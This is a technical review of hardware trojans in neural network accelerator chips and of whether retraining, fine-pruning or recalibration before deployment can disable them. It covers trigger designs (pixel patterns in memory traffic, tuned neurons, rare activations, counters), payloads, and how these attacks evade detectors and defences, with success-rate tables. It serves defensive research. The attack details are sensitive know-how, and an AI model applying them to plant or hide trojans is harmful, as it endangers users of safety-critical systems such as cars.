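# Pre-deployment training defences against hardware trojans in neural networks

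## Hardware trojans in neural network chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture, that stays dormant until a set condition occurs. On a chip that runs a neural network, a trojan can make the network give wrong answers even though it answers correctly everywhere else.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a hardware trojan attack on a traffic sign classifier. The team altered a single neuron, which lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 94.7% to 94.6%. They then added a square of three by three pixels to the images. When the network ran as ordinary software, it still classified these images correctly. With the trojan circuit in place, it assigned every image with the square to a class the team had chosen. An owner who tested the altered network before sending it to the chip maker would therefore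 have found nothing wrong. The team synthesised the circuit with commercial chip-design software but did not have a chip made, so the result applies to a design rather than a physical device.

Such an owner has little control over the chip but fully controls the network until the handover. This raises the question of whether retraining, pruning or recalibrating the network before then can stop an undetected trojan from working.

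### What the chip computes

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. Its output, called its activation, is a = σ(w·x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which then normally stay fixed, while the activations vary from image to image. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the device reports the class with the highest logit. A circuit that raises one logit above the others therefore determines the reported class, whatever the earlier layers computed.

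An accelerator is a chip built to do a neural network's calculations quickly and on little power. An ASIC has its circuits fixed in silicon. An FPGA can be reconfigured by loading a file, called a bitstream, that sets how its logic blocks connect. Accelerators also differ in how much of the network a trojan inside them can access. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) examines a commercial accelerator that is too small to hold a whole network. It receives weights and inputs in portions from shared memory, with no information about the network they belong to, so a trojan there has to pick out its targets from a stream of numbers. Other accelerators serve only one network and assign each neuron to a known piece of circuitry, so an attacker can attach the trojan directly to the neuron of interest.

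A trojan's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what it does once active. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) surveys the published designs. Many triggers respond to a rare value or pattern in the input, some to a sequence of rare inputs, and others to control signals, such as many accesses to the same memory address. A trigger can also depend on time, so that nothing happens until a device has been in service for months. A few trojans have no trigger and are always on, so ordinary testing is likely to reveal them unless they affect only certain images.

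Payloads vary as much. Published ones replace weights, alter the arithmetic or a layer's output, disturb the clock signal, or rewire the connections between processing units. Other payloads leak data or drain the battery. Retraining a network doesn't help against those two, so only payloads that change the network's answer matter here.

### From training to use, and who could tamper

The first step is training. The owner may train the network in-house, pay an online service to do it, or download a finished network from a public repository such as Hugging Face. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a paid service can manipulate the training data or the network and return a network that behaves normally on normal inputs. Anyone who uploads a network to a repository can do the same.

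A software toolchain then converts the trained network into the form that a given accelerator runs. The first step is usually quantisation, which rounds the weights from 32-bit floating-point numbers to a narrower format, often 8-bit fixed-point. A compiler then rearranges the weights to suit the chip's memory and writes the instructions, and another program loads the result on to the device. In the traffic-sign network of Warnecke and colleagues, quantisation lowered accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49% with no attacker involved. Owners therefore expect the chip to be slightly less accurate than the software, so they can miss a trojan that lowers accuracy a little.

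For FPGAs, the toolchain may also generate the accelerator. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates an attack at this stage on FINN, an open-source compiler. The attacker adds the trojan to the code used to turn the compiler's output into a circuit, without changing the trained network. A rogue employee, or anyone who controls one component of the compiling environment, could do this.

The designers of a general-purpose accelerator often finish before the network it will run exists. They usually buy some ready-made blocks from other firms, combine them, and use software to translate the whole design into logic gates and then into a layout. A designer, a block vendor, or somebody who intercepts the files between companies could insert a trojan at this stage. An outside factory, called a foundry, usually then makes the chip, and it could swap the layout for a doctored copy. Warnecke and colleagues point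 out that a single dishonest party along this chain is often enough to insert a trojan.

Tampering can continue after a device is deployed. An intruder with access to an FPGA's bitstream can change the circuit. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built receives its substitute weights only at this stage, for example in a repair workshop or through a remote update.

The hardware vendor is best placed to insert a trojan. Amgain and colleagues assume a vendor who receives the owner's network with all its weights, plus a few sample images for checking performance, and who can alter both the network and the chip. Training the network in-house on clean data does not protect the owner against such a vendor.

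### Backdoors in the weights and faults at run time

Two other attacks produce similar symptoms. In the first, the learned backdoor, the attacker adds images with a trigger pattern and a false label to the training data, and the network learns to associate the pattern with that label alongside its normal task. The backdoor is stored in the weights, so every copy of the network contains it and makes the same errors on any machine, including the one on which the owner tests it. Some attackers create the backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the data.

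A hardware trojan turns the trigger into a wrong answer in the circuit, so searching the network alone does not find it. Amgain and colleagues tested detectors of triggered images on their own traffic-sign networks, which were meant for a hardware trojan, and on networks with an ordinary backdoor written wholly into the weights. One detector, IBD-PSC, flagged all triggered images in the networks with the ordinary backdoor. In the networks meant for the trojan, it flagged between 4% and 22% of triggered images, depending on the variant, and almost exactly the same share of clean images, which is no better than guessing. Two other tools, which examine a network rather than its inputs, found nothing in either kind of network, so their failure reveals little about hardware trojans in particular.

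The traffic-sign attack also alters the weights of a single neuron, which makes the square easier for the circuit to recognise. An owner who retrains the network can at least affect that part of the attack.

The other related threat is the induced fault, which an attacker causes while the device runs. The best-known method, Rowhammer, flips bits in a memory chip by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of cells. Lasers, electromagnetic pulses and glitches in the clock or power supply can also cause errors. The chip itself is built as designed, and the attacker needs some form of access at the moment of attack. Sources disagree on how practical this is. Warnecke and colleagues cite work in which a single flip could take days, while Lee and colleagues cite an attack that flipped about 20 bits in under 100 seconds, roughly enough to reduce a quantised network to random guessing.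 A trojan is more dependable because it does the same thing each time its trigger occurs. But a weight replaced by a trojan affects the network in the same way as one corrupted by Rowhammer, so research on surviving one attack is partly relevant to the other.

### Why inspecting the chip is hard

The direct remedy would be to examine the chip. Manufacturers already test finished chips by applying inputs and checking the outputs. This catches trojans that activate often and have obvious effects, but it is poor at finding rare triggers. For example, a colour patch of three by three pixels has 27 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^65 possible patches. Even if a trojan responds to many similar patches, a tester who does not know where to look is unlikely to find one by chance.

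Another approach is to measure side effects such as power consumption, because added circuitry draws extra current. However, manufacturing differences between chips can hide the effect of a small trojan. The trojan of Warnecke and colleagues enlarged the accelerator by 0.24%. Amgain and colleagues report that theirs takes up 0.1% of the chip's area or less and mostly adds less than 0.05% to power consumption, though on one compact accelerator it added 3.4%, which is much easier to notice. They call the trojan practically undetectable, but they inferred this from its size and ran no hardware tests.

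Many of these measurements also need a reference chip of the same design that is known to be free of trojans. If the designer or the vendor of a purchased block inserted the trojan, every chip of the series contains it and no such reference exists. However, Lee and colleagues mention one method that does not need a reference because it combines high-resolution sensing with machine learning.

The remaining option is to take the chip apart and photograph it layer by layer under an electron microscope. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) tested this method. According to the abstract circulated by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2022), one team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and a second team looked for differences between the layouts and the finished chips. The trade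 magazine Electronics For You reported that the second team found every change in the three chips with larger features but had difficulty at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dirt could obscure a whole row of cells. There were about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

That result is better than much of the trojan literature would suggest, but it assumes that the original layout is free of trojans. A trojan that was already in the layout when it reached the foundry would match the photographs, so the searcher would have to recognise malicious logic inside an unfamiliar design. The effort also grows with every chip examined, and a chip that has been taken apart in layers for the microscope cannot then be used in a car.

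Prevention at the design stage also has limits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against a red team of three. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weakness that the attackers could exploit.

Some protections work while the chip runs. Designers can add spare processing units that repeat part of the work, or circuitry that lets the chip prove its calculations are correct. Both add cost, and a customer who buys a finished accelerator cannot retrofit them. The customer could instead run the network in software and compare the answers. Checking every image this way would defeat the purpose of the accelerator, and checking a sample reveals a trojan only if the sample contains the trigger. The network is the only component the customer can change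 freely.

### Documented cases

The US Department of Defense first discussed hardware trojans publicly in 2005, according to conference slides by Puschner and colleagues. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in the silicon of military-grade FPGAs and in secure boot modules, which check a device's software as it starts. Neither is a neural network chip, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents have not been widely observed in deployed deep learning accelerators. The accelerator trojans described above, including *FINN-Tro* (September 2026), are all research demonstrations.

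Warnecke and colleagues tested their trojan under near-real conditions, in a commercial accelerator design running on an FPGA. By replacing 30 weights, the trojan made a network classify stop signs as right-of-way signs in 78% of the images that carried the trigger. Amgain and colleagues reached 100% on traffic signs, but their payload overrides the logits directly, so the gap between the two rates does not only reflect the difference between a synthesised circuit and a working device.

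The lack of known incidents is only weak reassurance, because a trojan that fires once every few months would pass for a random hardware glitch, and few victims would have reason to take the chip apart. But the attack demands a great deal from the attacker. Warnecke and colleagues consider states and multinational corporations the likely perpetrators, and military and aerospace systems the kind of targets that would justify the effort.

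### Defending the network and measuring the result

A pre-deployment training defence is a change that the owner makes to a network before it goes on to the chip, intended to make a possible trojan fail. The term "training" is used a little loosely. The owner may fine-tune the network (train it a little further, usually on clean data), prune it (remove neurons or weights), or recalibrate it (reset scales, number ranges or the order of neurons without a new training objective).

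Let x be an image whose true class is y, and let x′ be the same image with the trigger added. On the compromised chip, the original network classifies x as y but x′ as t, the class the attacker wants. A successful defence produces a network that classifies both images as y on the same chip. The owner must find this network without knowing the trigger, the payload, or whether there is a trojan.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images classified correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's chosen class, t. Amgain and colleagues exclude images that already belong to class t, since these would count as successes even without an attack. Without the trojan, at most 0.6% of triggered images were classified as t through ordinary error, so a perfect defence should bring the rate down to about that level. A defence can lower the attack success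 rate without restoring correct answers, because it may divert an image from class t into another wrong class, in which case the car still misreads the sign.

Nearly all the experiments use at least one of four public image datasets. The accuracies below are for Amgain and colleagues' unaltered networks.

- MNIST contains handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, in 10 classes; accuracy is about 99%.
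- CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes; accuracy is about 93%.
- GTSRB contains German traffic signs, which the experiments scale to 32 by 32 pixels, in 43 classes; accuracy is between 94% and 98%.
- ImageNet contains photographs of all kinds of objects, here at 224 by 224 pixels, in 1,000 classes; accuracy is 66% or 72%, depending on the network.

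The same three-by-three square covers about 1% of an MNIST, CIFAR-10 or GTSRB image and less than 0.02% of an ImageNet one.

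## What the trigger reads, and whether retraining can change it

The argument for retraining as a defence against a hardware trojan has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The trojan acts only when its circuit detects a particular signal.
2. That signal depends on the network's weights.
3. The owner can change the weights before the network goes on to the chip.
4. So the owner can stop the trojan from acting.

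The first premise holds for any trojan with a trigger, and the third holds for any owner who has the trained network. Whether the signal depends on the weights varies by trigger.

Retraining can change what the trigger reads without stopping the trojan. Let r(x′, W) be the value that the circuit reads when a triggered image x′ passes through a network with weights W, and let τ be the threshold above which the trojan fires. Retraining replaces W with new weights W′, which stops the trojan only if the reading falls far enough that r(x′, W′) ≤ τ. If W has no influence on r, retraining cannot help.

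When an owner is deciding whether to retrain, the source of a trigger's signal matters more than the type of circuit. The signal can come from the input, the network's activations, or something outside the network, such as a count. Hardware engineers usually sort triggers by circuit type, as *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) does. A combinational trigger fires when several signals take set values at the same moment, while a sequential trigger needs a series of events and often contains a counter. Circuit type isn't enough to determine what retraining can do, because a combinational circuit can monitor the pixels of an image as easily as the activations of a hidden layer.

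### Triggers that read the input

The simplest input trigger compares a few pixels at a fixed place in the image with a stored pattern. It needs little circuitry but is fragile, since camera noise changes the pixel values, and cropping or rotation moves the pattern.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, designed a sturdier trojan that sits in the memory controller, the block that passes data between an accelerator and its external memory. The supplier of this block could carry out the attack without access to the network or the toolchain, because an accelerator typically has room for only 100 to 300 kilobytes of data on the chip. Everything else passes through the controller, including the input images, weights and hidden-layer activations.

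The trojan first has to find the image in this traffic. In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, an extended version of the same work, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that the image made up less than 1% of the data read from memory in every network they examined, and less than 0.2% in VGG, a large image classifier. Their method relies on the usual order of layers. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the image, and end with at least one fully connected layer, in which every neuron has a separate weight for each output of the previous layer. A fully connected layer therefore reads many weights but writes very few results.

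The trojan counts reads and writes. A burst of writes marks the end of a layer. For each layer i, the trojan calculates the ratio of reads to writes, ρᵢ, and divides it by the next layer's ratio to get dᵢ = ρᵢ/ρᵢ₊₁. It treats any dᵢ above 2,000 as the end of the network, so the next data to arrive is a new image. Hu and colleagues simulated this on three accelerator designs with several families of networks. They found that d was between 0 and 2 for most layers but reached tens of thousands or more at the last layer.

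The trojan then has to recognise the trigger image. Each memory request carries 64 bytes, enough for a piece of eight by eight pixels. The circuit turns every pixel black or white and saves the first piece whose share of black pixels is close to a set value. It compares this reference pixel by pixel with each later piece that has a similar share of black pixels, and counts a match when more than 57 of the 64 pixels agree. It fires after enough matches. The trigger image is a fractal, a pattern that repeats the same shape at ever smaller scales, so its pieces still resemble each other after resizing or cropping.

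Hu and colleagues tested the trigger on a fractal of 900 by 900 pixels. Cropping it to 800 by 800 had almost no effect, and the trojan still fired 89% of the time when they kept only a random square of 256 by 256. With rotations of up to 40 degrees it fired 97.3% of the time. Heavy cropping, rotation and blur together lowered the rate to 91%. Ordinary photographs seldom set it off: about 0.02% of the 1.28 million ImageNet images did (roughly 256), and none of the 60,000 images in either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. (Zhao and colleagues give the ImageNet rate as 0.2% in their 2019 text but 0.02% in their table.) Adding a second reference piece removed all the false alarms. The team emulated the trigger in software and synthesised the circuit to estimate its size, so nobody has shown these rates on a finished chip.

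Retraining can't change what this circuit reads. The pixels pass through the memory controller before the network multiplies them by any weights, so r depends only on the image. The step that locates the image depends on the size of the network's layers, not the values of its weights. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 512,000 weights to read, whatever their values.

Changing the size of the layers might work better, but the last layer still stood out when Hu and colleagues simulated a version of VGG with convolutional layers in place of its first two fully connected ones. They also argue that accelerators that process several convolutional layers together would not hide it, because these still compute fully connected layers separately. Severely pruning the last layer could also help. But with d in the tens of thousands and the threshold at 2,000, the owner would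 have to cut that layer's reads by a factor of 20 or more, on an accelerator that skips the removed weights. Hu and colleagues report no tests on pruned networks. The owner's remaining option against this kind of trigger is to make the payload harmless.

### Triggers that match an internal state

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, moved the trigger inside the network. Their attacker picks one input image and calculates the activations it produces at a certain depth. The trojan fires when the chip produces nearly the same activations.

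Their notation makes the role of the weights clear. Let H₀ be the input image and let layer l compute Hₗ = fₗ(Wₗ·Hₗ₋₁), where Wₗ is the layer's weights and fₗ its fixed function. A trojan in layer l compares the incoming values Hₗ₋₁ with those that the chosen image produced. For a trojan in the third layer these values are

H₂ = f₂(W₂·f₁(W₁·H₀)).

They depend on W₁ and W₂, so the second premise is true here, but they don't depend on W₃ or any later weights. An owner who fine-tunes only the last layers, a common way to save time, would leave this trigger unchanged.

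A trojan in the first layer reads H₀, the image itself, so its trigger is an input trigger and retraining has no effect on it. Clements and Lao included the first layer in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed the network's answer for 97 to 100% of the trigger images by altering fewer than 0.4% of that layer's neurons.

Deeper in the network, the attack needed very few neurons. In one MNIST experiment, Clements and Lao altered on average 0.03% of the fifth layer, about two of its 5,880 neurons, and the network misclassified the chosen image every time. Its answers to all the test images stayed the same. However, these experiments simulated what happens after the trojan has fired. They only sketched the trigger circuit, which they say should respond when the internal state closely resembles the stored one, and did not specify how closely.

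If the circuit requires an almost exact match to its stored state, a little fine-tuning of the earlier layers may be enough to stop the trigger from working. But a circuit that tolerates larger differences, so that the trigger survives camera noise, will also tolerate some retraining. Training the network again from a new random starting point would be more reliable, because the neurons would take on different roles and the stored state would no longer correspond to the chosen image.

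To work, retraining would also have to come after the attacker had fixed the trigger, but by then the weights are part of the circuit. Clements and Lao assume that the customer wants the weights wired permanently into the chip for speed, so the attacker knows all of them. An owner who retrains the network before sending off the design only gives the attacker the new weights.

### Triggers that wait for a rare value

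A trojan can also be triggered by an unusual activation that isn't tied to any particular image. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes one such trojan, the Input Interception Attack. The attacker is the contractor who builds the hardware and has the network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights and a set of images for checking that the circuit works.

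The team ran 100 such images through the circuit design and recorded the outputs of the first fully connected layer. They then picked values between three and four standard deviations from the mean, which occur rarely. In their example, these ran from 1,833 to 1,943 and from −1,906 to −1,746. The trojan fires when any output of the layer falls in the chosen range, and its payload replaces the next image with a stored one.

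The trojan fired 20 times in a test with 1,000 images. The attacker doesn't need to show the device a special picture, but can't choose when the trojan fires. A rate of 2% is high for something meant to stay hidden. If every firing caused a wrong answer on the next image, accuracy would fall by up to two percentage points, which the owner could still mistake for the usual loss from quantisation. Odetola and colleagues report how often the trojan fired but not how many wrong answers it caused.

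The layer's outputs depend on its own weights and those of all earlier layers, so retraining changes how often the trojan fires and could make it fire more often. Suppose, for simplicity, that the outputs follow a normal distribution, that retraining leaves their mean unchanged, and that the attacker's range initially lies between 3 and 4 standard deviations from the mean. If retraining narrows the spread by a quarter, the range lies between 4 and 5.3 standard deviations from the mean, and outputs fall into it about 40 times less often. If retraining widens the spread by a third, the range lies between 2.25 and 3 standard deviations from the mean, and outputs fall into it about eight times more often. The trojan would then do more damage, but the owner would also be more likely to notice it.

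The owner could mislead the attacker about the activations instead of changing the weights. Odetola and colleagues suggest multiplying the pixels of the checking images given to the contractor by random factors, so that the contractor sees the wrong range of outputs. They report no test of the idea, and a contractor could get around it in two ways. If each image has a single factor, as their equation implies, a convolution of the image is multiplied by the same factor, so a contractor who guesses the original brightness can undo the change. A contractor who has the weights could also run the network on similar images from a public dataset. Another suggestion is to divide the layers among several unrelated contractors so that none of them has the whole network, though this makes the project more complicated.

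### Neurons tuned to a small square

The triggers described so far don't require any change to the network. The attacker in the traffic-sign example also alters the network, so that a very simple circuit can recognise the trigger. Amgain and colleagues, whose work appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, explain why this is necessary. They took a network with an ordinary learned backdoor and looked for a neuron whose activation would reveal whether the trigger was present. No single neuron reliably separated triggered images from clean ones, so a circuit would have had to monitor many neurons at once, which would make it larger and easier to find.

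They therefore tuned between one and three neurons to respond strongly to the three-by-three square. In the simplest variant, the total from one neuron in the first layer is negative for ordinary images and positive when the square is present. The chip stores each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which gives the order of magnitude, and 23 for the remaining digits. The sign bit is 0 for a positive number, so the trojan only has to check that bit. It has to do this before ReLU sets negative totals to zero.

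The other variants use the exponent. In this format a positive number equals m × 2^(e−127), where m lies between 1 and 2 and e is the exponent field. Adding 1 to e doubles the number, so the circuit can distinguish large activations from small ones without any arithmetic on the remaining digits. The three-neuron version uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers and fires only if all three exponents exceed their thresholds.

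Amgain and colleagues measured the attack on three standard network designs, LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, without any defence. They tried two versions of the one-neuron attack, one with a fixed square and one with a square optimised for the network, and both had the same success rates. All figures below are attack success rates averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | One neuron, with trojan | Three neurons, with trojan | Altered network on clean hardware |
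|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 100% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 96.0% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.1% |

The three-neuron version does slightly worse because its neurons sit deeper in the network, where the square affects them only through earlier layers. The attacker has to estimate that effect from sample images. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, five samples gave a success rate of 70%, and 500 gave 98%. Samples from a single class were enough for a success rate above 90%. Using more neurons also raised the success rate but lowered accuracy on clean images. Nine neurons in nine layers gave a success rate of 97.7% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 92.9% for the unaltered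 network.

The alterations behind the main results reduced clean accuracy less, by at most 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, 1.0 on GTSRB, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet. An owner who trained the original network could notice a loss of 2.8 points, but someone who downloaded the altered network has nothing to compare it with.

Of all these triggers, this one depends most directly on the weights, because it works only if a few neurons keep the response that the attacker gave them. Take the one-neuron version, with weights w, bias b and threshold τ. The trojan fires when w·x′ + b > τ. If retraining changes the weights by Δw and the bias by Δb, the trojan falls silent only when

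w·x′ + b + Δw·x′ + Δb ≤ τ.

The change therefore has to cancel the whole margin by which the neuron exceeded the threshold. When the circuit reads exponents, this margin can be wide. Suppose the trojan fires at values of 8 or more and the square produces an activation of 30. Retraining would have to lower this activation by almost three quarters, because the trojan would still fire at 10. In the tests, fine-tuning left the success rate of the one-neuron attack at 100%.

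The three-neuron version is in one way easier to defeat, because it stops working if any one of its neurons falls below its threshold. But the owner doesn't know which neurons or layers the attacker has chosen, so the retraining has to reach all of them.

The circuit can read a neuron only in the part of the chip that computes it. The attacker knows in advance which part that is only if the accelerator was built for one network. For a general-purpose accelerator, Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls the toolchain and uses it to send the altered neurons to the tampered part of the chip.

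Whether the owner can retrain a network after it has been altered depends on who altered it. Amgain and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, the owner downloads an altered network from a public repository and can try to undo the alteration by retraining the network before sending it to the dishonest hardware maker. In the second, the hardware maker alters a clean network after receiving it, so any retraining before the handover comes too early.

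### Triggers that count

A counter trigger does not depend on the image or the network. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* counts the images that the chip processes. It fires either on every Nth image (periodic mode) or on the Nth image and all later ones (persistent mode). The attacker needs no access to the training data or the trained network.

On an FPGA board with N set to 5, the most damaging form of the trojan raised one class's logit and stayed active. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.19% to 10.00%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, and on MNIST from 92.96% to 10.12%.

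The effect of the periodic version of the same trojan depends little on the network. It forces every fifth image into one class, which is correct for about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 84.19% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 69.4%, and the measured accuracy was 69.8%. If the owner retrained the network to 90% accuracy, the same calculation would give 74%, because the network would do better on the other images but the trojan would still force every fifth one into the same class.

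FINN's verification missed the trojan because it passes a single input through the design and resets the design's state each time, so a counter set to trigger at N = 5 never gets past 1. Processing a few dozen images in a row on the finished chip would expose that setting. However, the attacker chooses N. At 30 images a second, a 32-bit counter would take about four and a half years to reach its highest value, which is longer than any acceptance test lasts.

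Retraining also cannot change other triggers outside the network, because their signals do not pass through the weights. Hu and colleagues mention circuits that respond to the supply voltage or to a sensor, and Amgain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hu-Fu, in which someone activates the trojan through a physical wire. However, a trojan that identifies particular weights in order to replace them, like that of Warnecke and colleagues, reads values that the owner can change.

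### Combined triggers

An attacker can combine several conditions in one trigger. Amgain and colleagues tested this with two squares, one in each bottom corner of the image, and a separate neuron tuned to each. When the circuit required both squares, the attack's success rate was 0% with either one alone and 100% with both. When either square could activate the circuit, one was enough for 100%. The team also describes triggers that need several patterns in a set order, or that become active only after a certain time or number of inferences, but reports no success rates for them.

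If a trojan needs all its conditions at once, the owner can stop it by disrupting just one through retraining. For example, a trojan that waits for a million inferences and then for a square in the image will never act if the neuron no longer responds to the square. If any one condition is enough, the owner has to disrupt them all, which retraining cannot do when one is a counter.

The second premise holds for triggers that read activations beyond the first layer, but fails for triggers that read pixels or count. An attacker generally needs the weights to design an activation trigger, and an attacker who has the weights may well receive the retrained ones too. An attacker who knows nothing about the weights is generally limited to triggers that read pixels or count, which retraining cannot change.

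| Trigger type | What it reads | Do new weights change it? | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: image in memory traffic (Zhao and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | Pixels, after locating the image from counts of reads and writes | No, unless the layer sizes also change greatly | How such networks normally order their layers; neither the weights nor the toolchain |
| Activation: one stored internal state (Clements and Lao) | All the values entering one layer | Yes, if retraining reaches the layers before the trojan; no, if the trojan is in the first layer | The architecture and all the weights |
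| Activation: a rare value (Odetola and colleagues) | The outputs of the first fully connected layer | Yes, but the trojan may fire more often as well as less | The architecture, the weights and about 100 sample images |
| Activation: tuned neurons (Amgain and colleagues) | The sign bit or exponent of one to three neurons | Yes, but the response has to fall below the threshold | The architecture and the weights, which the attacker must also be able to alter, and a few sample images |
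| Counter (*FINN-Tro*) | The number of inferences | No | How the compiler generates the circuit; nothing about the trained network |

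## Fine-tuning and pruning to remove the trigger signal

When a trojan reads activations, the owner can try to retrain the network before the handover so that it no longer produces the activations that trigger the trojan. Retraining a suspect network predates all the accelerator trojans described so far. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) reported in *Neural Trojans* that retraining stopped 94.1% of triggers, but the trojan they tested was entirely in the network's weights.

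### Retraining against a trojan in the weights

Liu and colleagues consider a system designer who buys a ready-made block containing a trained network, which the vendor has also taught a hidden task, the trojan. They built such networks for MNIST, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 300 neurons and 10 outputs. The trigger was a picture of the digit 4 printed in a computer font. They trained each network on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed fours, and gave all the printed fours one label of the attacker's choice. They made ten of these networks, one for each label, and an eleventh without a trojan. On 152 new printed fours, the ten networks gave the attacker's label 99.2% of the time on average.

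The team then continued training from the vendor's weights, using only handwritten digits with correct labels. Each update moves every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the network's error:

w ← w − α∇E(w).

Here E is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This method does not require knowing the trigger, because the updates are supposed to overwrite whatever the vendor has hidden. The average rate fell below 10% with more than 10,000 images, and to 5.9% with 12,000, a fifth of the number used in the original training.

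These averages suggest that retraining damaged the hidden task without correcting it. In one of the ten networks, the attacker's label was 4, which is the correct label for a printed four. If that network had still classified nearly every printed four as a 4, the average would have been at least about 10%. It was 5.9%, so after retraining this network must have misclassified at least 41% of the printed fours.

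Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer must have correctly labelled images and be able to change the weights, which rules out a chip with the weights fixed in its circuits. A more important limit for hardware trojans is that when added circuitry produces the wrong answer, the buyer can disrupt only the network's recognition of the trigger. In the networks Liu and colleagues tested, the weights both recognised the trigger and produced the wrong answer, so damaging either function was enough to disable the trojan. They left the detection of trojans in added circuitry to existing hardware tests.

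Later work on retraining often makes the same assumption, that the weights hold the trojan. The survey by Jin and colleagues describes a method that relies on it, fine-tuning several sub-models and keeping the one that gives the best defence. Removal is difficult even when the trojan is in the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, calls complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. The methods tried in the programme can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that the treated network is clean.

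### Six defences against tuned neurons

Amgain and colleagues tried six defences on networks in which they had tuned one or three neurons to the three-by-three square. The tests represent a case where an owner downloads an altered network and applies a defence before sending the network to the hardware maker. All six come from research on ordinary backdoors or on other attacks against the network alone.

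Plain fine-tuning works much like the retraining of 2017.

Fine-pruning adds a pruning step before fine-tuning. The owner runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron. The owner then prunes the least active neurons first, on the theory that an ordinary backdoor uses neurons that stay inactive until the trigger appears. When accuracy begins to fall, the owner stops pruning and fine-tunes the remaining network to recover the lost accuracy.

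Fine-pruning would probably remove the neuron used in the simplest version of the one-neuron attack, because that neuron outputs zero for clean images. Amgain and colleagues therefore adjusted the neuron's bias and the scale of its weights before the pruning test, so that it was active on clean images too. The change is slight, as they say, but it means that their general claim that the attack evades defences without any adaptive design does not hold for fine-pruning. They give no result for the unadjusted neuron.

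The third defence is based partly on BEAGLE, a forensic method for a defender who has found a few images that activate a backdoor. BEAGLE separates the trigger from those images so the defender can add it to others. Fine-tuning on triggered images with their correct labels then teaches the network to ignore the trigger. In this test the defender received real triggered images from the exact attack, which is far more than an owner could normally expect.

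Amgain and colleagues list the fourth defence only as CLP. In research on backdoors this usually stands for channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, which needs no images at all. A channel is the output of one set of sliding weights in a convolutional layer. For each channel, the method calculates from the weights an upper bound K on how strongly the output can react to a small change in the input. It then removes every channel for which

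K > μ + u·s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of K within the layer and u is a setting chosen by the owner. A channel that reacts violently to a small patch should stand out. However, Amgain and colleagues kept their scaling factor at 1, so they mostly flipped the signs of existing weights or set them to zero, and did not enlarge them. A rule that looks for unusually strong channels may therefore find little to object to.

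The two remaining defences were tested only on ResNet-18. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original so that its hidden layers respond most strongly to the same parts of each image as the copy's. Democratic Training was designed for a different attack, in which adding the same small disturbance to almost any image makes a network misread it. It fine-tunes the network so that its answers depend on many internal features instead of a dominant few.

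### Attack success after the defences

The one-neuron attacks, with either a fixed or an optimised square, kept a success rate of 100% on all four datasets. The three-neuron attack also stayed at 100% on MNIST, but its success rate fell slightly on the other datasets, as the following averages over five runs show.

| Dataset | Network | No defence | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with triggered images | CLP |
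|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 96.8% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 93.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
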